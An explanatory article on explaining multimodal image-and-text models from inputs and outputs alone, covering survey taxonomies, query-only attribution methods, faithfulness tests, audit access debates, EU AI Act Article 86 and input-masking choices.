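# Explaining the decisions of multimodal models from inputs and outputs alone

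## What it means to explain a multimodal model as a whole

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in two or more kinds of data, or modalities. The most studied pairing is images with text, and these models answer questions about photographs, write captions and match pictures to descriptions. Their behaviour depends on a very large number of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from inspecting them why a model gave one answer rather than another. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give reasons for such decisions.

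Some researchers explain a multimodal model by studying its internal parts. Others change the image or text it receives and measure how the output changes. This second approach explains the model as a whole, because it uses only inputs and outputs and treats everything in between as one function. It is less common. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research from January 2020 to early 2024 and found that most explanations drew on attention, the mechanism by which many current models weigh parts of their input against each other. Attempts to adapt model-independent methods to multimodal models were limited and often required a lot of computation.

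### The parts that stay closed

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a multimodal model that answers in text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector, often a few simple neural-network layers, converts those numbers into a form that a language model can process alongside words. The language model uses the converted image and the text to generate an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

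Some multimodal models output a score instead of text. CLIP, which is widely used for image search, has an image encoder and a text encoder and scores how well an image and a text match. These differences in design matter little when explaining a model as a whole. The model is a function *f*(*v*, *t*) of an image *v* and a text *t*, and it returns an answer or probabilities over answers.

Suppose a hospital has a model that takes a chest X-ray and a clinical note. The X-ray has a hazy patch low in the right lung, and small letters in one corner show that it came from a portable machine. The note describes a 67-year-old with three days of fever and a cough. The model answers "pneumonia". It may have based this on the hazy patch, on the fever and cough, or on the combination of the patch and the fever. It may also have relied on the letters in the corner, since staff bring portable machines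 to patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The answer would be the same in all four cases, and a doctor would want to know which one applied.

### The survey's levels and its definition

*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts research on explaining multimodal models into work on data, on the model, and on training and inference. It divides the work on the model into five levels. At the token level, researchers examine how single pieces of the image or text affect the output. At the embedding level, they study the vectors into which the model converts those pieces. The neuron level covers single units and groups of them, and the layer level covers whole layers with their attention heads. At the architecture level, the coarsest, researchers treat the model as a whole and ask whether they can explain its decisions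 that way.

Dang and colleagues define architecture analysis as "independent of any specific model structure or internal mechanism". They give attention in transformers and the convolutional units of older image networks as examples of such mechanisms. A method that meets the definition should work on any multimodal model. The name can be confusing because "architecture" usually refers to how a model is put together. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of language models, sorts methods by whether the model has an encoder, a decoder or both, which is close to the opposite sense.

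Some of the methods the survey lists do not fit the definition. Its table of architecture analysis has 21 methods. One is Grad-CAM, which needs the gradient of the answer's score with respect to a layer inside the network (a measure of how the score responds to tiny changes in that layer). Another is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network one layer at a time. A third, LVLM-Interpret, displays attention. For future work on architectures, Dang and colleagues call for research into the roles of different components and the flow of information between them. That research would require access to the model's internals. On the survey's project page, they summarise the whole model part of their scheme as "model internals".

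This is probably because they group these methods by the type of explanation the user gets, such as a heat map, text or an interactive display. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and from a closed-box method look much alike, even though the two methods require quite different things from the model.

### Could the method run with queries alone?

Under a stricter test, a method yields a whole-model explanation if someone can carry it out using only queries, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. A method that needs a gradient, an activation (the value a neuron takes for a given input) or an attention weight fails this test.

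Existing labels don't reliably identify methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. *VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) classes class activation mapping as "model-agnostic", although the technique takes its heat map from the last convolutional layer. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-hoc" for any method that explains predictions after training, so its post-hoc group includes a variant of Grad-CAM. Methods labelled "gradient-free" may also need access to the model's internals. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) has a section on gradient-free and perturbation-based methods, and several of them remove or disturb feature maps inside the network.

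Of the methods that fail the test, Score-CAM, from the same section, comes closest to passing. It takes the activation maps of one inner layer, enlarges each to the size of the image, and uses it as a mask (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It then runs the model on every masked image and weights each map by the score that the answer receives. Score-CAM fails only because its masks come from inside the model; the rest is ordinary querying. An older method called RISE passes because it draws its masks at random.

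Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) claim that the method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* covers every transformer, and transformers now make up most of the field. But the method multiplies each attention map by its gradient before combining the layers, so it requires access to the model's internals.

Four of the 21 methods clearly pass. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the output for each, and fits a linear model whose weights show which parts pushed the answer up or down. SHAP divides the output among the parts of the input by their Shapley values, which average each part's contribution. Some versions of SHAP need access to the model's neurons, but the version that samples altered inputs needs only queries. VALE applies SHAP to an image classifier. DIME (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) pairs images with texts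 from other examples to separate what each modality adds from what the two add only in combination.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Queries alone? |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | Yes |
| SHAP | Outputs with parts of the input missing | Yes, when sampled |
| DIME | Scores for re-paired images and texts | Yes, if the model returns scores |
| VALE | The same as SHAP, for its heat map | Yes |
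| DeepLIFT | Every neuron's activation, compared with a reference value | No |
| Grad-CAM | Activation maps and gradients | No |
| Score-CAM | Activation maps | No |
| Relevance propagation | A backward pass through every layer | No |
| Chefer and colleagues | Attention maps and gradients | No |
| LVLM-Interpret | Attention weights | No |

Some work that would qualify appears in other parts of the survey. Dang and colleagues list MusicLIME, which applies the LIME idea to songs and their lyrics, under applications of data explainability, and several methods that alter the input under "input and output".

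They also pair architecture analysis with a group called architecture design, which has a different purpose because its methods mostly build new models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can name, which for an X-ray might include "opacity in the lower lobe", and then computes its answer from those concepts. Developers need training data labeled with the concepts, and the model may be less accurate as a result of this design. Even if it works well, it does not explain the model that the hospital already has. Lyu and colleagues also distinguish models that are understandable by design from explanations of an existing model.

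Surrogate trees are a less clear case. Some researchers train a decision tree to imitate an existing network, and in principle they could do so from the network's outputs. But the tree is a separate model, and its branches explain the network only as far as the two agree. Other methods in the group replace the network's last layer, which requires access to the weights.

### How much a query returns

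A method that passes the test may still be unusable in a given case, because providers differ in what they return. Sun and colleagues note that developers of large language models often restrict direct access.

At a minimum, a user sees the model's text output. The hospital's model returns "pneumonia", and after an edit to the X-ray it returns "pneumonia" again or something else. If the model picks its words partly at random, the user can repeat the query and count how often each answer appears. This estimate is imprecise. With 100 repeats and a true frequency of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the user couldn't reliably detect a drop to 88%.

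Some providers also return the probabilities of the tokens that the model produced, so the user can see "pneumonia" fall from 0.95 to 0.70 even though the answer has not changed. But if an edit flips the answer to "no acute finding", the user loses the probability of "pneumonia" when it matters most, because the output now includes only the probability of the new words.

Probabilities for any chosen continuation solve this. The user supplies the answer, and the model returns how likely it was to give it, whatever it would have said on its own. For an answer of several tokens one adds up the logarithms:

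log *p*(answer | *v*, *t*) = Σₖ log *p*(tokenₖ | earlier tokens, *v*, *t*)

With this kind of access, a user can track the probability of "pneumonia" through every edit and compare it with that of a rival answer. For a classifier, the log-odds of two answers, log(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ), equal the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. This is useful for methods such as DIME, which Lyu and colleagues define on logits.

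Explanations from inputs and outputs alone usually can't use embeddings, the vectors that represent an input inside the model. In the pneumonia model, embeddings are an intermediate product, so reading them requires access to the model's internals. CLIP is an exception because its encoders output embeddings, and the match score comes from comparing them. The full weights provide the most access, since one can use them to compute every gradient and activation.

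### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one input. It explains, for example, why the model answered "pneumonia" for this patient. A global explanation covers behaviour over many inputs, such as how often the hospital's model depends on the note more than on the X-ray. Knowing one is not enough to know the other. If we know only that blanking out the X-ray changes the answer in 300 of 1,000 cases, we can't tell whether this patient was among the 300. Likewise, a heat map for this patient is no evidence about the other 999.

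The literature does not always use "global" to mean explaining a model as a whole. Natarajan and Nambiar call SHAP a "global approach", but they use it to compute values for one image at a time.

With two modalities, a local explanation of one can also depend on the other. When Lyu and colleagues run LIME on a multimodal input, they alter one modality and hold the other constant. A map of the X-ray made this way holds for the X-ray *with that note*. If the note described a fall from a ladder instead of a fever and cough, the same X-ray might get a different map, because the model might then depend on the ribs.

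### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. If the model answered from the word "fever", a heat map that highlights the hazy patch is unfaithful, but a radiologist will probably find it convincing. A map that highlights the letters in the corner looks absurd but could be faithful. If it is, it is more valuable than the first map, because it shows the hospital that it should not trust the model.

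VALE can produce a plausible explanation without reflecting how the classifier made its decision. SHAP finds the most influential point in an image, a segmentation model cuts out the object at that point, and a separate vision-language model describes the cut-out. The vision-language model's prompt includes the classifier's answer, and the model sees a complete object even if the classifier depended on one corner of it. Natarajan and Nambiar then score the text by its overlap with descriptions written by people. A high score means that the text resembles what a person would write, but it is no evidence about the classifier. A fluent description of a ship would score just as well if the classifier had relied on the water.

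Wang and colleagues tested something closer to faithfulness. They multiplied each image by its heat map, with half of the pixels muted, and measured how much of the original answer's score was lost. With *Y* for the score on the full image and *O* for the score on the masked one, the loss is max(0, *Y* − *O*)/*Y*, and a good map should keep it small. Over 2,000 photographs, the average loss was 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 47.0% for RISE. RISE, which uses random masks and no access to the model's internals, therefore did about as well on this measure as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients. However, masking raised the score on fewer images with RISE (14.0%) than with Grad-CAM (19.6%). Score-CAM's lead is somewhat suspect because it builds its maps from the scores of masked images, which the test also uses to judge them. The model was also an image classifier that took no text input.

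The check needs only queries, even when the explanation method needs more, so an outsider with access to the model's scores could repeat it on any heat map that a developer publishes. Researchers have not agreed on a version of it for multimodal models. Kibria and colleagues found that researchers mostly evaluate explanations of these models unsystematically, with little regard for the differences between modalities.

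## Reasons for and against leaving the internals out

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also query it, so an explanation based only on inputs and outputs uses less information than the developer has. Researchers give several reasons for leaving the internals out anyway, but there is a serious objection to each.

### When the interface is all there is

Most people who depend on a model can't inspect its internals. A hospital might send X-rays and notes to a vendor's server through an application programming interface (API) and get back an answer and perhaps some probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) write in *UNBOX* that companies increasingly deploy vision systems this way and show users only output probabilities.

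UNBOX, a method by Carnemolla and colleagues, is designed to identify what an image classifier associates with a class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. An image generator makes an image from a short description, and the classifier returns its probability for the class. The program compares this probability with a moving average of earlier scores to check whether the description is improving. Two language-model agents then revise the description, and the loop repeats. The highest-scoring words form the explanation. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the background, these words revealed spurious correlations. Carnemolla and colleagues report results competitive with methods that use weights and gradients. However, UNBOX explains a class rather than a single decision, and it can only find what the generator can draw.

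They also claim that LIME and SHAP can't run under these restrictions, which is wrong for the query-only versions.

Carnemolla and colleagues call a model a "black box" even if its interface returns probabilities, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, a limited view of the model's inner workings. Vendors can change what each product returns, so before choosing a method, the hospital should read the current documentation and check whether it can keep using a fixed version of the model.

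The objection to this argument is that vendors choose to withhold the internals, and regulators could require them to give access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deeper access without letting them copy the model. An auditor could develop tests on a mock version and submit them to run on the real one, or work on site under a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues worry that query-only access will become the standard if auditors get used to it. That is a good reason for regulators to demand deeper access, but a hospital that subscribes to a model has little power to do so.

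### Comparing models of different design

An attention head in one model may have no counterpart in another, so findings about internals are hard to compare across models. Comparing models by their responses to queries avoids this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access in AI auditing, lists independence from a system's inner workings among the advantages of black-box audits.

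*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. TRACE divides an image into small regions and draws random sets of a fixed size. For each set, it gives the model an image with only those regions intact and a baseline image in place of the rest, then records the probability of the answer. It keeps the best sets, draws new ones that are more likely to include the same regions, and repeats this before returning the best set found.

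Gu and colleagues ran this search on two versions of CLIP, on the image classifier ResNet-101, and on two models that answer in text, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA. The score was the probability of a class for the classifiers and of an answer token for the text models. They also used the selected regions to correct hallucinated answers on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in an image. A single masking step corrected 94.44% of these answers for Qwen2.5-VL and 96.00% for LLaVA. The experiments show that the search doesn't need a model's weights, but all five models have public weights, so they don't show that it works through a commercial interface.

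Using the same procedure on two models doesn't make their numbers comparable. A drop of 0.2 in a class probability may not mean the same as a drop of 0.2 in a token probability, and the baseline image may resemble one model's training data but not the other's. Counting changed answers is safer. Suppose a hospital blanks out the X-ray in the same 1,000 cases for two vendors' models, and 300 answers change for one and 700 for the other. The hospital then knows that the second model is more sensitive to this edit, but not why. A vendor who wanted to change that sensitivity would probably have to examine the model's internals.

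### The decision belongs to the whole system

The weights are only part of what produces an answer. Software may shrink the X-ray before the model receives it, or cut off a long note after a fixed number of words. A filter may then replace the model's answer with a refusal. If the software cut off the line about a recent fall, a researcher who runs the full note through the weights would explain a decision the system never made. Queries to the deployed system pass through all of these steps.

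*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of such audits as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", but "guaranteed" is too strong because the vendor may have updated the model since the decision, or the auditor's interface may have different settings from the hospital's. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

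They also argue that sending every query through the whole system has a drawback, because an auditor can't study the filters separately from the model. If the hospital's system returns a refusal for an X-ray, queries alone may not show whether the model or a filter produced it. The engineer who has to fix the problem needs to know which it was, even if it doesn't matter to the patient.

### Internal tools and mixed encoders

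Most tools for studying internals come from research on language models. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that these tools transfer poorly to multimodal models. Such a model may use a convolutional network for images and a transformer for text, which share no common unit for tracing a decision across both. Because some layers mix information from the modalities, changing an activation that came from the image can have unpredictable effects on the combined representation. Researchers explain some behaviours of language models with circuits, small groups of components that do an identifiable job. Agarwal thinks the influence of one modality on another is too spread out to isolate in this way.

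He makes a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a few active features. Training a separate autoencoder for each modality hides what the modalities share, and training one on all of them quickly becomes intractable.

His own demonstration uses the logit lens, which shows what token a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. He applied it to a language model that also takes in a graph. The predictions developed from layer to layer at the text positions but stayed the same at the graph positions. He tested one tool on one unusual kind of model, so the result is weak evidence about image-and-text models. The survey by Lin and colleagues covers many internal studies of image-and-text models, and researchers have traced circuits in some of these models.

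Even if Agarwal is right about internal tools, input-output methods aren't necessarily better. He writes that they "offer no visibility into the internal dynamics of the model". He mainly criticizes methods that explain each modality separately, whether or not they need access to the model's internals. In his example, a model diagnoses pneumonia although the clinician sees no sign of it on the X-ray. One map highlights parts of the lung and another highlights words in the note, which suggests that the model used both, but it actually relied on the phrase "common cold" and ignored the image.

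A query-based map of the X-ray could have revealed this, because no edit to the image would have changed the answer and every weight would have been close to zero. But heat maps are often rescaled to use the full range of colours, which makes even tiny weights look important.

### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations. He calls the first Granger-style modality influence, and it ties the explanation to how much the model depends on each modality. One replaces modality *m* with a neutral reference, such as a blank image, and measures the change in the output:

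Δ*f*ₘ = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₘ)|

One then runs the explanation method on both inputs and measures how much the explanation for *m* changes, Δ*E*ₘ. For some constants αₘ > 0 and βₘ ≥ 0, every input should satisfy

Δ*E*ₘ ≥ αₘΔ*f*ₘ − βₘ

If blanking out the X-ray lowers the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.95 to 0.30, an explanation that barely changes fails to reflect the model's dependence on the X-ray. The inequality doesn't catch explanations that overstate a modality's role, although Agarwal says the rule does. If the model ignores the X-ray, Δ*f*ₘ is zero and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so a heat map that highlights the lung passes however much it changes. Catching it would also require an upper limit on Δ*E*ₘ.

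Synergistic faithfulness means that the highlighted parts of each modality must be sufficient and necessary. Keeping only those parts of one modality, with the other modality unchanged, should leave the output within a small tolerance of the original, and removing only those parts should change it by at least a set amount. This works well when the model needs both modalities. But if the model ignores the X-ray, removing parts of it changes nothing, so a correct explanation that gives the X-ray no importance fails the removal test. A correct explanation can also fail this test if the hazy patch and the fever are each enough for the diagnosis, because the model can still use one when the other is removed.

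Unified stability limits how much an explanation may change after a small edit. A change that preserves the meaning of the X-ray should barely affect the map of the X-ray, and a tiny change to the X-ray should barely affect the explanation of the note. In Agarwal's example, a captioning model described a white dog next to a bicycle. A slight change to the image didn't alter the caption, but it changed the ranking of concepts in the explanation, and "memes" scored above "puppy".

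None of these checks needs the weights if the explanation method doesn't.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can understand directly, rather than explain them afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

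Agreement with a model's predictions doesn't make an explanation correct either. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could match the predictions fairly well by using race, and an explanation based on it would give a defendant a false reason. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical.

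The argument about imperfect agreement applies to methods that build a second model, such as LIME's linear fit, but not to a direct report of a query. "With the letters covered, the probability of pneumonia fell from 0.95 to 0.60" is a measurement of the model itself, not an approximation, though people can still read too much into it. Rudin's own discussion of X-rays supports this use. She describes a network that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, and writes that even an explained black box would have exposed the problem.

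Her alternative also depends on whether an understandable model of similar accuracy exists. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age, sex and prior offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a bird with examples it learned in training. It is about as accurate as the network it was based on, but it doesn't take text. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple, though she presents this as a theory. It is still unclear whether an understandable model could match a large multimodal one on an X-ray and a note together.

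Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for these decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal is to make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could already ask vendors for these figures before buying a model.

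### What an auditor can miss

An auditor usually wants to know not only why a model gave one answer, but also whether it will fail in ways nobody has seen yet. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Suppose covering the letters changes none of the answers in 1,000 randomly chosen cases. At 95% confidence, the letters could still matter in up to about 0.3% of similar cases, and the test gives no assurance about X-rays from a different hospital.

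Access to a model's internals can provide stronger evidence than inputs and outputs alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against tailoring than a list of examples in which the model didn't do it. Access to the weights also lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and fine-tune the model to look for abilities that training has suppressed.

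They also criticise explanations from queries more directly, arguing that many methods for finding counterfactuals (small edits that change the answer) don't reliably identify which features caused the output. A dishonest developer, they add, can exploit explanation methods to make harmful decisions look harmless.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable, calling black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. Casper and colleagues accept that internal tools are imperfect and that full access doesn't make an audit rigorous. I think their case is stronger for claims about everything a model might do than for one decision, where the hospital mainly needs to know how the model's answer for this patient changes with a few specific edits.

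### What people without the weights can do

The hospital can rerun the patient's case with the letters covered, the fever removed from the note, or a different X-ray. It should save the exact inputs, settings and model version used for the decision, or it may end up explaining a newer model. It can also make the same edits to past cases to see whether the problem is common.

The patient usually can't query the model at all, but can ask the hospital to run a particular test, such as covering the letters. Whether the hospital has to give any explanation depends on the law.

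### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. In the version of 27 July 2026, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, the right may have limited practical effect because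 the EU's data protection law contains an equivalent one.

A model that diagnoses pneumonia would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act normally treats such models as medical devices under Annex I. But Annex III covers emergency patient triage, so if the hospital used the model to decide which emergency patients to see first, a patient who had to wait could have a claim.

The date from which the right applies is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy from before this year's amendments, gives 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law came into force in late July. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, and Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. It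 neither amends nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The right may have little practical force before December 2027.

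Input-output evidence could probably meet part of the requirement. To explain the system's role, the hospital has to describe its own procedure, including who saw the output and whether they could overrule it. This information can't be found by querying the model or inspecting its weights. To explain the main elements of the decision, the hospital could tell the patient that the model gave a low priority, that adding a high fever to the note would have raised the priority, and that replacing the X-ray made no difference. A patient can understand and challenge that explanation. The duty also falls on the deployer, which often doesn't have the weights, so many deployers couldn't comply if the requirement were interpreted to include internal analysis.

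Article 86 doesn't say how faithful an explanation has to be. Rudin raised the same problem with the EU's data protection law, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or complete. This matters because people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action, as a manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium (2025) notes. If a hospital chose only the edits that made its decision look reasonable, its explanation could be clear and still leave out the one the patient needed.

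## Removing part of an input and scoring the change

Most whole-model explanations use the same basic experiment. A researcher divides the input into parts, replaces some of them, queries the model again and turns the new output into a number. If *S* is that number, (*v*, *t*) the original image and text, and (*v*′, *t*′) the edited pair, the measured effect is

Δ = *S*(*v*, *t*) − *S*(*v*′, *t*′)

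In the hospital example, Δ might be the fall in the probability of "pneumonia" after an analyst covers the hazy patch. Its value depends on how she divides the input into parts, what she replaces the removed part with, and which output number she compares.

### Dividing the input

The simplest way to divide an image is a grid of squares. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues object in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (2023) that a grid breaks up meaningful regions. One square on the X-ray might hold half of the hazy patch and a piece of rib. Superpixels, groups of similar neighbouring pixels, follow visible edges better. EAGLE, a method from *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), uses them.

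Other researchers use a segmentation model to divide the image into whole objects. This gives fewer parts and therefore far fewer combinations, because there are 2ᴹ ways to keep or remove *M* parts. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) reports an average of seven objects per image on one set of visual questions. Seven objects give 128 combinations, compared with 65,536 for a grid of 16 squares.

However, the explanation can only name things that the segmentation model found. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses the question to choose which region to alter. A parser picks out the main noun, such as "spoon", a detector draws a box around the object, and a segmentation model refines the box. When the detector finds nothing, the program alters the whole image. This happened in fewer than 3% of cases on two of the test sets but in about 19% on HallusionBench, mostly for questions about charts.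 A region chosen from the question also can't reveal a shortcut elsewhere in the image, such as letters in the corner when the question is about the lungs.

Text can be split into sentences, phrases or words. MExGen, from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024), starts with sentences and then splits only a few of them further, which saves queries. Deleting small parts can also be misleading, because it can change the meaning of the remaining text. If the note reads "no fever", deleting "no" adds a symptom instead of removing evidence.

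The largest part that can be removed is a whole modality, as in the first of Agarwal's requirements. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a single comparison between the full image and no image, because the probability of a word can rise and then fall as regions of the image are added back. A word that is equally probable with and without the image may still depend on it.

### Choosing the reference

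An image model requires a complete grid of pixels, so an analyst who removes part of an image has to put a reference in its place. The easiest reference is a single colour.

Even filling the removed part with zeros is ambiguous. Many models first normalise an image by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. After this step, zero is the mean colour, often a mid-grey. Black is −mean/std, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) sets out. Two analysts who both use zeros may therefore show the model different pictures if one inserts them before normalising and the other after. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also notes that parts of the image may already have the reference colour. Black squares over the black border of an X-ray change nothing, so the border scores zero even if the model uses it.

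Blurring removes fine detail from a region but keeps its overall colour and brightness. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred images, all-zero inputs and random noise, and found that blurring gave the best balance and disturbed the input least. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* rejects blurring because a blurred region can keep its meaning. Both can be right, because a reference close to the original image tends to retain more of the image's evidence. Blurring is a poor choice for the hazy patch because haze has little fine detail to lose.

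Goldshmidt (2025) found in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* that a mask cut exactly to an object's shape often leaves a recognisable silhouette. A rectangular box hides the silhouette but may also cover neighbouring objects, so Goldshmidt proposes a box that leaves those neighbours visible. With GPT-4o, this version ranked the object the question was about first in 60.6% of cases, compared with 57.6% for exact masks and 53.2% for plain boxes. Plain boxes changed the answers most despite having the lowest score, so a large change doesn't show that the analyst has isolated the right object.

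Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, avoids flat squares and silhouettes, but the new content can also affect the answer. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) masked the centre of each image, filled it in with versions of Stable Diffusion, and compared captions before and after. "A man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt", and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail". On photographs, captions changed less when the filled image was closer to the original. On a set of X-rays, caption scores barely changed with the quality of the filling. Yashwante and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the captions, so it is not evidence that inpainting is safe for X-rays.

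*Don't Just Look, Intervene* also fills the gap with Stable Diffusion, but guides it with a second model's list of content that would make the correct answer false. This is a good test of whether the model being explained responds to a relevant change. It is less suitable for measuring how much the original region contributed, because the new content supports a different answer.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) offers seven ways to fill the removed part of an image, including blur, white, the mean colour and a shift in hue. If a filling hides a concept, the change in the image's embedding should consist mostly of that concept. The method drops images with poor masks, such as those that cover the whole image, and gives a low score to concepts whose influence it can't measure reliably. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the concept has little influence on the model.

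With text, an analyst can delete the part. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes whole sentences, which usually leaves readable text, while deleting single words often doesn't. Replacing the part with a mask token keeps the text the same length, but the token's meaning depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that a diffusion language model learns to fill in masked positions, so it learns to treat the mask as an absence of information. Models that write one token after another, including most image-and-text models that answer in words, have had no such training. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which uses gradients, replaces both modalities at once, with a black image and padding tokens for the user's text. It keeps the surrounding template so that the input still has its normal structure.

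Finally, the replacement can come from another example. An X-ray from a different patient and the original note each look natural, but they may contradict each other. EMAP, a method for measuring how much a model combines its modalities, relies on such mismatched pairs.

### Lost evidence or a strange input?

A photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the answer changes, the model may have lost evidence it needed, or the square itself may have disrupted its processing, and Δ includes both effects.

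Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a model's score can fall because the altered inputs are unlike its training data. They took an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

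ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of explanation methods. For each method, it replaces the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images, trains new models from scratch and measures their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one. The basic gradient methods tested did no better than random, and only two ways of combining many noisy estimates clearly beat it.

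Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show why they thought retraining was necessary. Only four of its 16 features carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

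But ROAR tests newly trained models, and the question is usually about an existing one. A new model may learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. If two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test persistently favours blurry explanations. The hospital also couldn't run the test, because it has neither the vendor's training data nor a way to retrain the model.

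More recent work tries to correct the outputs instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when they black out other parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

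bias = *D*ₖₗ(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on complete inputs)

*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a model classifies 50% of the complete scans as healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is about 0.19.

Some of that shift towards "healthy" may be correct. If a tumour shows in only one place, covering random squares will sometimes hide it, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by leaving uncovered the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be, but the shift remains.

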